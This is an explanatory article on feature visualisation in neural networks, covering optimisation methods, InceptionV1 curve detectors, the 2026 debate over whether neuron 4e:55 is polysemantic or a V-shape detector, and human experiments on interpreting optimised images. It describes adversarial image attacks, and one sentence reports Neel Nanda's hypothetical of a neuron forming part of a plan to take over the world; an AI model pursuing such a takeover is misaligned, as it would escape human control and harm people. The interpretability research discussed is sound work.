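# Feature visualisation with optimised inputs in classifiers and other learned evaluators

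## How an input is optimised against a trained model

Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, is a technique for studying what a trained neural network, or one part of it, responds to. A researcher picks a number that the network computes, such as its score for the class "bell pepper", and a program changes an input step by step to make that number as high as it can. The researcher treats the result, called the optimised input, as a clue to what the network has learned to detect. Most of the published work concerns images, since people can look at an image and say what is in it, but the procedure does not require images.

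### Networks, units and scores

A neural network processes its input through a series of layers, each doing simple arithmetic. An image enters as a list of pixel values. The first layer multiplies those values by numbers called weights, adds up the products and, in most designs, replaces negative totals with zero. The next layer does the same with the results, and so on up to the output. During training, a program adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs come close to the right answers. Afterwards the weights stay fixed. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) describes the typical image network of the time as having 10 to 30 layers, with the first responding to edges and corners, the middle ones to shapes such as doors or leaves, and the final ones to whole buildings or trees.

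Each total comes from one artificial neuron, whose activation is the number it returns for a given input. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images in the early work, apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, and the neurons that share a set of weights make up a channel. For example, the network examined in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) has a late layer with 256 channels of 13 by 13 neurons each. A unit is one neuron or one channel. Researchers add up or average a channel's activations to get a single number for its response. A feature is the property of the input that the unit responds to, such as a curve, a patch of fur or a face.

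An image classifier computes a raw score S_c, called a logit, for each class c. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of class c is exp(S_c) divided by the sum of exp(S_k) over all classes k.

A learned evaluator is any trained model that takes an input and returns a score, so a classifier with one class singled out counts as one. The best-known learned evaluators are reward models, which developers train to score another AI system's behaviour so that the system can learn from the scores. The same procedure works on many other models, including networks that predict how much reward a game-playing agent will collect and networks that rate photographs. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) applies it to a model that predicts human brain responses in a scanner. The survey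 *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes a search for images that would make a captioning network produce "A bird is sitting on a branch". The resulting images showed branches and trees but no birds, which suggested that the network could mention a bird when none was present. The researchers confirmed this by erasing the bird from a real photograph and finding that the network still mentioned one.

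### The search

The method needs a score, an input that a program can vary, and some way of telling which variations raise the score. In symbols, the aim is to find

x* = the x that maximises f(x) − R(x),

where x is the input, f is the chosen score and R is an optional penalty on unwanted inputs. Without a penalty, the program repeats one update:

x ← x + η∇f(x).

Each entry of the gradient ∇f(x) is the rate at which the score rises as the corresponding number in x increases. The step size η is chosen by trial and error. With a penalty R(x), the program follows ∇f(x) − ∇R(x) instead. The program usually starts from random noise and stops when the score passes a threshold or levels off, or after a set number of steps. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still gives the update in this form.

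Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, can also compute the gradient of a model's score with respect to its input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) point out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that this search is similar to training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Without access to the model's internals, a program can try changes and keep those that raise the score, but this takes many queries. A colour image of 227 by 227 pixels contains 154,587 numbers, so testing them one at a time would take that many queries for a single step, whereas backpropagation needs one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

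Gradient ascent only finds a local peak, a point from which every small step leads down, and a different starting point may lead to a different peak. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* by starting from nine random images per unit. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. But their networks worked on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels wide. When they used patches 20 pixels wide, different starts no longer led to the same pattern. A single optimised image from a modern classifier therefore shows only one of an unknown number of peaks.

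### Which score to raise

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) describe the usual targets in *Feature Visualization*. A program can increase the activation of one neuron at one position, or the total activation of a whole channel, which they did for most of their pictures. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on the method, recommends channels because a network may have millions of neurons, too many to view a picture of each. A third target is the sum of the squared activations in a whole layer, which leads the search to strengthen whichever activations are already strong for the starting image.

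The target can also be a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons in a layer. *Probing the Probes* (2025) builds directions for concepts such as "boat" or "horse" and searches for images whose activations point the same way. Directions are useful because many individual neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to represent a model's activations using only a few active features out of many, in the hope that each feature will have a single meaning. *SALVE* (2025) runs activation maximisation on such features, with much the same penalties and random image changes that earlier researchers used for neurons.

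An input can be optimised for an output class by maximising either the class's logit or its probability. Maximising the logit usually gives the clearer image. Simonyan and colleagues tried both and gave the standard explanation, which is that the search can raise the probability by removing evidence for the other classes, without adding anything that looks like the target class. For example, if there are two classes with logits of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88. Raising its logit to 4 increases the probability to 0.98, but so does lowering the other logit to −2.

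There is a second explanation, which concerns the search itself. The gradient of the probability P_c is

∇P_c = P_c (∇S_c − Σ_k P_k ∇S_k).

At the start of a search on a classifier with 1,000 classes, P_c may be around 0.001, and because the gradient is multiplied by P_c, each step is then very small. Maximising the logarithm of the probability removes that factor. Nguyen and colleagues report in their survey that the logarithm works well, whereas Olah and colleagues found a similar trick no better than raw probabilities. These findings may be compatible, because the searches that succeeded with the logarithm were guided by a learned model of natural images, and Olah and colleagues write that such a model makes probabilities usable.

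Maximising a logit also has a weakness, because the resulting image need not contain anything that distinguishes the class from similar ones. For example, an image that maximises the "hartebeest" logit is likely to raise the "impala" logit too, since the two antelopes look alike, and may raise it more.

### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels, a and b, and the model is a single unit with weights 3 and 1, so f = 3a + b. The gradient is (3, 1) everywhere. With no penalty, gradient ascent increases both pixels without limit, with a growing three times as fast as b.

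Adding the penalty R = (a² + b²)/2 discourages large values. The gradient of f − R is (3 − a, 1 − b). With a step size of 0.5 from (0, 0), each step covers half the remaining distance to (3, 1), which has the same proportions as the weights. If the model stays the same but the penalty changes to R = (3a² + b²)/2, the gradient becomes (3 − 3a, 1 − b), which is zero at (1, 1).

| Step | First penalty: (a, b) | f | Second penalty: (a, b) | f |
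|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1.5, 0.5) | 5 | (1.5, 0.5) | 5 |
| 2 | (2.25, 0.75) | 7.5 | (0.75, 0.75) | 3 |
| 3 | (2.625, 0.875) | 8.75 | (1.125, 0.875) | 4.25 |
| Limit | (3, 1) | 10 | (1, 1) | 4 |

The unit's weights are still 3 and 1, but someone who saw only the second result would conclude that it weights the two pixels equally. The optimised input reflects both the model and the penalty, and a viewer cannot separate their effects by looking at the picture.

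Dropping the penalty does not avoid this, because some other limit must replace it. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the input to a fixed length after every step. For the two-pixel unit and a length of 1, their rule gives about (0.95, 0.32), again in proportion to the weights. If instead no pixel may exceed 1, as on a screen with a maximum brightness, the best input is (1, 1).

### Why unrestricted searches end in noise

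An unrestricted search against a classifier trained on real images typically produces a pattern that people don't recognise as the target class. Nguyen and colleagues show this on CaffeNet, an early classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They maximised the "bell pepper" output from a random start. CaffeNet classified the result as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained static. Engineers call such patterns high-frequency because brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. When the search starts from a photograph, changes too slight to notice can alter the classifier's answer, from "school bus" to "ostrich" in one well-known case. Researchers call these altered photographs adversarial examples.

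Optimisation can produce unnatural images partly because natural photographs are a minute fraction of all possible pixel arrangements, and the network is trained only on photographs. Training has not held down the scores of other images, so some of them can score highly. This does not explain why the optimised images contain high-frequency patterns in particular.

Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggested that the gradient is larger for fine detail because of how later layers weight their inputs. In the first layer of the networks they measured, the five filters for the coarsest edges had an average activation of 90, and the five for the finest edges had an average of 5.4. For later layers to use both, the connections from the fine filters would need larger weights to make up for the weaker signal. The gradient travels back through those same connections, so the larger weights increase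 it.

Olah and colleagues suspected that the layers that shrink the image on its way through the network cause high-frequency noise in the gradient, but said they did not fully understand the effect. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) later tested this. Max-pooling, a common shrinking step, keeps the largest activation in each small block and discards the others. On the way back, the gradient reaches only the position that had the largest activation and is zero at the others, which produces a checkerboard pattern. In ResNet50, a 50-layer classifier, the high-frequency content of the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step, and it did much the same in an untrained copy. Replacing max-pooling with averaging, which spreads the gradient evenly over the block, changed the pattern markedly. The paper studied heat maps of important pixels, which rely on the same gradient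 as optimised images. Since an untrained network has learned nothing, the result for the untrained copy shows that some of the noise comes from the network's construction and carries no information about features.

### Penalties, random shifts and image priors

A regulariser is a penalty or restriction that keeps the optimised input readable. The simplest is the penalty on large pixel values from the two-pixel example. Total variation, which is also common, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Yosinski and colleagues wrote each regulariser as an operation r applied after each step, so that the update becomes x ← r(x + η∇f(x)). They combined four of them. One shrinks all pixel values slightly, one blurs the image, one sets faint pixels to zero, and one sets pixels to zero if they contribute little to the score. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that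 gave recognisable pictures in different styles. For the same "gorilla" output unit, some settings brought out fine texture and others only sparse outlines.

Blurring also removes genuine fine detail such as edges, as *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) notes. Olah and colleagues avoided this by optimising the image's Fourier transform, which represents the image as a sum of waves from coarse to fine, instead of optimising its pixels directly. Their program adjusts the strengths of the waves, with the coarse ones boosted, and converts the result back into pixels.

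With two pixels, the coarse wave is the sum u = a + b and the fine wave is the difference v = a − b, so the score 3a + b becomes 2u + v. Suppose the program adjusts v through a variable w, where v = w/10. Without a penalty, one step of 0.5 from zero then gives u = 1 and v = 0.005, or about (0.50, 0.50) in pixels, where the ordinary step gave (1.5, 0.5). The score function is unchanged, but the search now brightens the image almost evenly before it changes the contrast much. With unlimited time, both searches might reach the same image. Olah and colleagues could not settle whether the Fourier version only speeds up the ascent or leads to different peaks.

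Another method is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that the search favours inputs whose average score stays high under such changes. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. A checkerboard that depends on exact alignment with the network's grid loses its effect after a one-pixel shift, while an eye or a wheel keeps most of its effect. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) gives a mathematical account of a similar effect in methods that explain individual predictions, where taking a gradient amplifies high frequencies and perturbing the input damps them. *Probing the Probes* still gets high-frequency artefacts from the plain search and limits them with random transformations, following Olah and colleagues.

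An image prior, a model or rule for how likely an image is to occur naturally, restricts the search more tightly. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) used a generator, a network G that turns a list of numbers (the code y) into a realistic image. The program adjusts the code rather than the pixels, searching for the y that maximises f(G(y)) − λ‖y‖, with λ = 0.005. It sends the gradient back through the classifier and then through the generator. The resulting pictures looked far more like photographs than any earlier ones. The generator had learned to turn the internal activations of one classifier, CaffeNet, back into images, and the pictures were worse for classifiers with a different design.

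This kind of realism is weak evidence about the classifier. The researchers chose their settings for picture quality, and they found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated a unit and how recognisable it was. A convincing petal might come from the classifier, the generator or both. In one experiment in the 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues trained CaffeNet on photographs with the colour channels swapped, and the optimised pictures came out in the swapped colours. The classifier had evidently overridden the generator's usual colours, although overall colour is a much coarser property than the shape of a petal.

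The same survey expresses all these remedies in one formula. Each step adds a push towards the target, a push towards images that are probable under some prior p(x), and optionally a little noise for variety. A penalty R amounts to an assumption about p(x). The first two-pixel penalty corresponds to assuming that both pixels follow the same bell curve centred on zero, and the second to assuming that pixel a varies less than pixel b. Without a penalty, the search treats every image, including static, as equally likely. Later priors, including those that use diffusion models, follow the same scheme.

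### Real images as the rival method

Instead of optimising an input, a researcher can run a large set of photographs through the network and keep those that activate a unit most strongly, often the top nine. These images cannot contain optimisation artefacts. A dataset also offers variety, because the researcher can look at moderate activations as well as extreme ones. Optimisation usually returns one extreme case.

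Photographs that strongly activate a channel also contain things the channel may not respond to. If a channel's top photographs all show a dog with a tennis ball, as in an example from *Learned Features*, the channel may respond to the dog, the ball or the two together. Nguyen and colleagues make the same point with a lawn mower on grass. If an image optimised from scratch to raise the "lawn mower" output also contains grass, they argue, we can be more confident that the unit responds to grass. This holds only to the extent that the grass did not come from the prior. Finding top natural examples also requires a suitable dataset, which may be missing when the training data are secret, and the top nine images can all show the same one of several features a unit responds to. In the network that Yosinski and colleagues examined, one channel's top nine images were all dog faces, but the channel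 also responded to flowers on a blanket in front of a webcam. The optimised images partly suggested this second response, while the top nine did not.

### From 2009 to 2017

The idea has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a neuron that fired in response to a bar of light at a particular angle. In 2009 Erhan and colleagues searched for inputs that strongly activate units in artificial networks, and named the method activation maximisation. Their networks were trained without labels and had no class outputs to maximise, so they studied hidden units. Optimising the input for some of these units produced shapes resembling digits.

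Simonyan and colleagues brought the method to ImageNet classifiers in 2013. They started from a blank image, used only the penalty on large pixel values, and obtained recognisable pictures in which several aspects of a class appeared together.

In June 2015, Yosinski and colleagues released software that shows every unit's optimised images beside its top natural examples and its live response to a webcam. With it they found a channel that responds to human and animal faces, although ImageNet has no class for faces. In the same month, Mordvintsev and colleagues at Google published the work that became known as DeepDream, in which a program alters an ordinary photograph to raise a whole layer's activations, until clouds turn into birds. They also found that images optimised for "dumbbell" had muscular arms attached, and suggested that the training images may never have shown a dumbbell without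 an arm holding it.

Nguyen and colleagues introduced their generator, a learned prior, in 2016. The following year, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert showed that simpler methods such as Fourier coordinates and random shifts could also produce detailed pictures, without a learned prior. They released their code and an appendix with an optimised image for every channel of the classifier GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1.

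## InceptionV1, an image classifier studied neuron by neuron

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014 and trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. After a few ordinary convolutional layers, an image passes through nine larger blocks, named mixed3a to mixed5b. Each block applies filters of several sizes side by side and joins their outputs into one set of channels. Researchers label a unit by its block and channel number, so 4e:55 is channel 55 of mixed4e. Chris Olah and a changing group of colleagues, first at Google and later at OpenAI, spent years studying these units. Their work includes a well-supported interpretation of a family of curve detectors and a much-disputed interpretation of 4e:55.

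### What the layers respond to

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert arranged their optimised images by layer depth. The images show edges in the first layer, textures in mixed3a, more elaborate patterns in mixed4a, parts of objects in mixed4b and mixed4c, and something close to whole objects in mixed4d and mixed4e. These categories describe a tendency the researchers saw in the images, and individual units can depart from it.

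The optimised images often suggested a narrower feature than the photographs did. The photographs that most activated one unit showed baseballs, but its optimised image showed only stripes. Another unit's photographs showed animal faces, but its optimised image suggested that it was responding to the snout. Showing the first unit striped objects other than baseballs would test whether it responds to stripes.

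### Several images for one unit

Each search returns one picture, even if the unit responds to several things. Wei and colleagues had earlier dealt with this by grouping the activations that training photographs produced and optimising an image for the centre of each group. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used a simpler method, optimising several images together with a diversity term that rewards differences between them.

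To compare two images, the program first summarises each one by how its channels respond together. If A_i(x, y) is the activation of channel i at position (x, y), the summary is a table of numbers called the Gram matrix:

G_ij = Σ_x,y A_i(x, y) · A_j(x, y).

The diversity term is then

D = − Σ_a Σ_b≠a cos(G_a, G_b),

where a and b run over the images and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two summaries have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. The program maximises D together with the unit's activation.

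Suppose a layer has two channels, one for fur and one for eyes. An image with a fur activation of 2 at one position and no other activations has the summary (4, 0, 0, 0), wherever the fur is. A second image with the same fur in another corner has the same summary, so the cosine is 1. The pair contributes −2 to D because the sum counts each pair twice. If the second image has an eye activation of 2 instead, its summary is (0, 0, 0, 4), the cosine is 0 and the pair contributes 0. The search can therefore increase D by changing what an image contains, but not by moving the same content around.

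For unit 97 of mixed4a, this method produced four different curvy patterns where the plain search had produced one. It also corrected a misreading of another unit in the same block. The plain search had shown two eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the researchers concluded that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. The photographs that activated the unit most largely supported this, and included a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur.

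The researchers noted that the pressure to make the images differ can add unrelated details, such as eyes. They also choose how many images to make, so a set of four can miss a fifth thing that the unit responds to.

### Curve detectors

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed studying InceptionV1 through its circuits, meaning small groups of units and the weights that connect them. They suspected that many readers would doubt that units detect anything a person could name. To answer them, they collected seven kinds of evidence about some units in mixed3b that seemed to detect curves, each at its own orientation:

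1. Images optimised for these units reliably contain curves.
2. The photographs that activate a unit most strongly contain curves at the expected orientation. Moderate activations come from imperfect curves or from curves at a slightly different angle.
3. The units respond as expected to artificial curves with varied orientations, curvatures and backgrounds. Straight lines and sharp corners do not activate them strongly.
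4. When the researchers rotated a photograph that activates one unit, its response faded and the unit for the next orientation took over.
5. The weights leading into a unit amount to a method for detecting curves, which a person can read and follow.
6. The later units that use its output detect things made of curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. The researchers set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand, following the same method, and it behaved much like the original.

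Only the first item depends on optimised images. If the curves in those images had come from the search method, such as the choice of regulariser, the artificial curves in the third item would not have activated the units. The hand-set weights are an even harder test, because someone who misunderstood the units would be unlikely to build a working copy.

None of this rules out a second, rarer function. *Curve Detectors*, a longer article in the same series, tests for one by sorting photographs at many levels of activation, including weak ones, and concludes that any second function would have to be rare. The researchers did find weak responses to edges and angles, but counted these as a natural extension of how the network detects curves. The argument over 4e:55 depends on the same kind of judgement about which things are related.

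The article also claims that the curve neurons together cover every orientation. Sparse autoencoders later trained on the early layers of InceptionV1 revealed more curve detectors, which fill gaps between the orientations of the individual neurons. They also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with a more consistent meaning. The earlier interpretation of the individual neurons still held, but the list of curve features had been incomplete. Studying neurons one at a time could not have revealed a feature that the network represents only through a combination of neurons.

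### Activation atlases and the noodle test

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI and Google studied combinations of units. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes a program that runs photographs through the network and records how all the channels of a layer respond at one position in each. It arranges hundreds of thousands of these records on a flat map, with similar ones close together, then divides the map into a grid and averages the records in each cell. Finally, it optimises an image for each average. Each image in the atlas is therefore based on activations that photographs produced, whereas an image optimised for a single unit shows an extreme case that may never occur in practice.

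The researchers also made an atlas to show how the network tells two classes apart, in this case frying pans and woks. Much of it was unsurprising, with squarish frying pans and rounder, deeper woks, but noodles also appeared among the evidence for "wok". So the researchers added noodles to the corner of frying-pan photographs, which fooled the network 45 per cent of the time.

This is stronger evidence than the noodles in the atlas alone, because the prediction could have failed, whereas a viewer can explain almost any picture after seeing it. The noodles in the atlas might also have come from the way the program made the image, but the test used ordinary photographs, so artefacts of optimisation could not affect the result. The researchers also changed one thing and observed the network's answer, which tests whether noodles influence the network or merely turn up in photographs of woks.

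The attack failed more than half the time, so noodles are only part of what separates the classes. The test also doesn't show how much of the 45 per cent is due to noodles and how much to covering part of the photograph. Placing a patch of rice or plain grey in the same corner would show this. Because the test measures only the network's final answer, it does not identify which units respond to noodles.

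According to OpenAI, other attacks that people designed with the atlas worked up to 93 per cent of the time. These exploited detectors that the network uses for more than one purpose. For example, adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale could change the classification to "great white shark", apparently because the same detector responds to a baseball's red stitching and a shark's gums and teeth, which look similar. Such a detector might seem to mix unrelated concepts to someone who hasn't noticed the resemblance.

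### Neuron 4e:55 as the standard polysemantic unit

Unit 4e:55 first appeared in *Feature Visualization* in 2017. Images optimised for it with the diversity term showed cats and foxes, but also cars. The researchers took this mix as a sign that single neurons may be the wrong units for understanding a network.

Three years later, Olah and colleagues made it their main example of a polysemantic neuron. They said it responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They considered whether these might share some subtle feature, but rejected the idea because the optimised images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. AISafety.info's introduction for newcomers, *What are polysemantic neurons*, uses the same neuron to explain the term.

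The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more features than neurons stores unrelated features in overlapping combinations of neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent a cat as (0.87, 0.5), a car as (−0.87, 0.5) and a spoon as (0, −1), if we allow negative values for simplicity. The second neuron outputs 0.5 for both cats and cars, although they are unrelated. A later unit can still detect cats by giving the two neurons weights of 0.87 and 0.5, which produces about 1 for a cat and about −0.5 for a car or a spoon. If a cat and a car appear together, the neuron values add up to (0, 1) and the later unit outputs only 0.5. The arrangement therefore works best for features that seldom occur together.

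If 4e:55 works this way, looking for what cats and cars have in common won't explain the neuron, because the network could just as well have paired cats with another object. Researchers would first have to separate the features, which sparse autoencoders are designed to do.

*Zoom In* also presented a circuit in which superposition seemed to occur. One block contained a clear car detector, and in the next block its signal spread into several units that looked like dog detectors. The researchers concluded that the network was storing "car" across units that mainly detected other things.

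### The V-shape reading

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew both conclusions. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the standard examples of superposition were misread. The blogger thezvi quotes Cammarata's account of neuron 4e:55 in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata opened a grid of cat and car images that he had seen hundreds of times, and for the first time spent a few seconds asking what one thing they might all show. The answer seemed obvious to him: "it's a V-shape neuron".

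A pointed cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle both have that outline. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* says that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't activate it. Other reported triggers include V-shaped flames and V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat.

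These examples are not equally informative, because some fit either reading.

| Photograph | Expected if the unit detects cats and cars separately | Expected if it detects V shapes | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face | Active | Active | Active |
| Front of a car | Active | Active | Active |
| V-shaped flame | Inactive | Active | Active |
| Corner of a pool table | Inactive | Active | Active |
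| Nose of a bullet train | Unclear, as it resembles a car | Active | Active |
| Dobermann's face | Inactive | Unclear | Inactive |
| Snail's shell | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

The flame and the pool table are the strongest evidence for the V shape. The snail's shell fits both readings. The dobermann is harder to judge, because its head is rather wedge-shaped and could be called V-shaped. How strongly the neuron responds to each photograph also matters. If a flame produces only a small fraction of the activation that a cat does, the V shape explains less of the neuron's behaviour than these examples suggest.

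Cammarata later moved closer to the old description. HeadTopics reports that a revision of 30 October clarifies that the neuron does detect cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature they share. This is a weaker claim than "V-shape neuron", because it no longer implies that the shape alone is enough to activate the neuron. But it still contradicts superposition, which gives no reason for the things that share a neuron to look alike. Work on the curve detectors suggests that researchers could test the claim by drawing V shapes at different angles, without fur, whiskers or paintwork, and comparing the neuron's response with its response to a cat.

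### What the optimised images contributed

The images were useful in 2017, when adding a diversity term showed that the unit responds to both cats and cars. A single optimised image would probably have suggested only one. The difficulty arose in 2020, when the researchers used details in the images to rule out a shared feature.

That inference has two problems. First, whiskers can raise the unit's activation whether it detects V shapes or cats. By mixed4e, a unit receives signals from earlier units that already respond to parts of animals and cars. If it detects pointed outlines partly by adding up signals from cat-face and car-front units, the search will still produce a cat with whiskers, because that is an effective way to activate it. The image shows what raises the activation, but not why the network combines those features. Second, the diversity term can add eyes just to make the images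 differ, and eyes were among the details the researchers relied on.

The fullest account of Cammarata's criticism of the images comes from a Chinese news article, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026). On this account, the search takes shortcuts to reach the highest activation. ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs, with such distinctive features, that whiskers and fur get into images for units that mainly detect something else. Cammarata's team tuned the regularisation so that the search stays closer to the way real photographs activate the unit, and looked at what drives the unit down as well as up.

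The second change is especially informative. A unit's total can fall far below zero as well as rise above it before the network replaces negative totals with zero. Researchers call these two directions the neuron's poles. The negative pole of 4e:55 showed round things, including round faces, balls and wheels. If the unit detected only cats and cars, there would be no obvious reason for round objects to affect it differently from other irrelevant ones, and wheels are part of a car. Wheels are less visible from the front, though, so they might also lower the total of a car-front detector. Researchers could have made this check much earlier, because *Feature Visualization* had already mentioned optimising for a very negative example.

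In the other disputed case, the optimised images seem to have misled the researchers more directly. The supposed dog units produced images of dogs, so the car signal looked out of place there. According to 高, dogs so outnumber cars in the training data that the search settled on a dog and could not move on to anything else. The dog was a local peak that the training data made much easier to reach. Cammarata's team traced the signals, cut connections one by one, and found that these units detect whether an object faces the camera and looks symmetrical, which can be true of a car seen from the front as well as a dog. Cammarata counts more than a hundred such pose detectors in InceptionV1.

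Cammarata also has an argument about this circuit that does not depend on pictures. If the network had stored "car" in a combination of dog units, some later unit would need to read that combination back out, as the unit with weights of 0.87 and 0.5 does in the example with cats and spoons. He reports that nothing in InceptionV1 does this. He adds that he never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no one who has published one.

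Cammarata reached the V-shape reading by looking again at familiar images with a different question in mind, not by producing a better optimised image. In 2020 he had been looking for a nameable object, and he could not tell from the images that the answer was a shape. Other researchers have tested how reliably human participants interpret such images. Both readings also assume that an optimised image activates the unit by the same route as a photograph, a separate question that researchers have examined in InceptionV1.

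### How far the argument reaches

Cammarata claims more broadly that most neurons have one main function, and that apparent exceptions usually come from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron first detects one feature and then comes to detect related ones as training continues. In one language model, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

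Cammarata's evidence from image models comes largely from retraining. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the last layer's units were easy to interpret. He trained versions with ordinary improvements to the design, keeping the size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the units in that layer are easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader units, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than units that mixed unrelated things. This counts against the idea that networks mix features because they run out of neurons, at least for this family of classifiers. But people judge whether a unit is easy to interpret by looking at pictures, and his team had also improved the way it made them, so the percentage depends on the viewer and the regulariser as well as on the network.

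IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. He also thinks that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic, and that it is "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The loose definition matters for 4e:55, because a determined viewer can find something in common between most pairs of objects. A proposed link is better supported if it predicts the neuron's responses to objects that weren't used to come up with it, and the flame and the pool table may be such objects.

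Nanda's other objections would stand even if the V shape were correct. He argues that researchers must also explain how neurons work together in circuits. According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, cites two other critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that current understanding covers less than 0.01 per cent of top models' inner workings.

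Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, have one main function. In 2023 his project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, though the two figures are not directly comparable, as thezvi points out. When Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL, he judged that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way, so most of the remaining doubt is about what counts as one meaning.

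Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies less on that judgement. It tested descriptions of language-model neurons partly by using them to predict when the neurons fire, and found that the neurons were predictable and could be described concisely. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that describing a model's computation takes about as few neurons as sparse-autoencoder features. That makes neurons practical to study, though a neuron can still have several meanings.

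Anthropic, where Olah now leads interpretability research, published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* in November 2026. Its researchers found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This result alone fits both explanations. It would be expected if most neurons have a single function, but also under superposition, which works best when the features that share a neuron seldom occur together.

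## Experiments on whether people learn from the optimised images

The argument over 4e:55 relied on what a few specialists saw in images they had known for years. Researchers in Tübingen have run several experiments to test whether other people can learn anything reliable from such images. Participants look at images for a unit, then predict how the unit will respond to photographs they haven't seen. Optimised images usually help them, but ordinary photographs have generally helped as much or more.

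### The forced-choice task

The basic task comes from *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020). In each trial, the participant sees one set of reference images that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1 and another set that activate it very little. They also see two new photographs, called queries. One query is among the photographs that activate the channel most, and the other is among those that activate it least. The participant picks the query they think activates the channel more, rates their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learns whether the choice was right. Random guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time on average.

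The reference images are either optimised images, made with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, or top natural examples from ImageNet. The researchers chose extreme queries to test how helpful the images could be under good conditions.

Scores on this task overstate how often participants know the answer, because guessing alone gives a score of 50 per cent on average. If a participant knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest, the expected score is p = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2p − 1. A score of 82 per cent therefore corresponds to knowing the answer in 64 per cent of trials.

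### Photographs did better than optimised images

In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with optimised images and 92 per cent of the time with photographs. Without reference images they scored close to 50 per cent, so the optimised images gave them some information about the channels. But with photographs, participants were also highly confident much more often and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

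The second experiment had 23 participants and varied how many reference images they saw.

| Reference images | Score with optimised images | Score with photographs | Share known, optimised | Share known, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: nine strong and nine weak | 82% | 92% | 64% | 84% |
| Second experiment: nine strong and nine weak | 72% | 91% | 44% | 82% |
| Second experiment: one strong image only | 65% | 73% | 30% | 46% |

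The last row is closest to how publications often present the method, with one image per unit. On that evidence, a reader who sees one optimised image can predict the channel's response in fewer than a third of cases, even when the two photographs differ almost as much as possible in how strongly they activate the channel. The first two rows describe the same set-up, but the score for optimised images fell by 10 points between experiments while the score for photographs barely changed. This makes the size of the photographs' advantage less certain than the fact that they have one.

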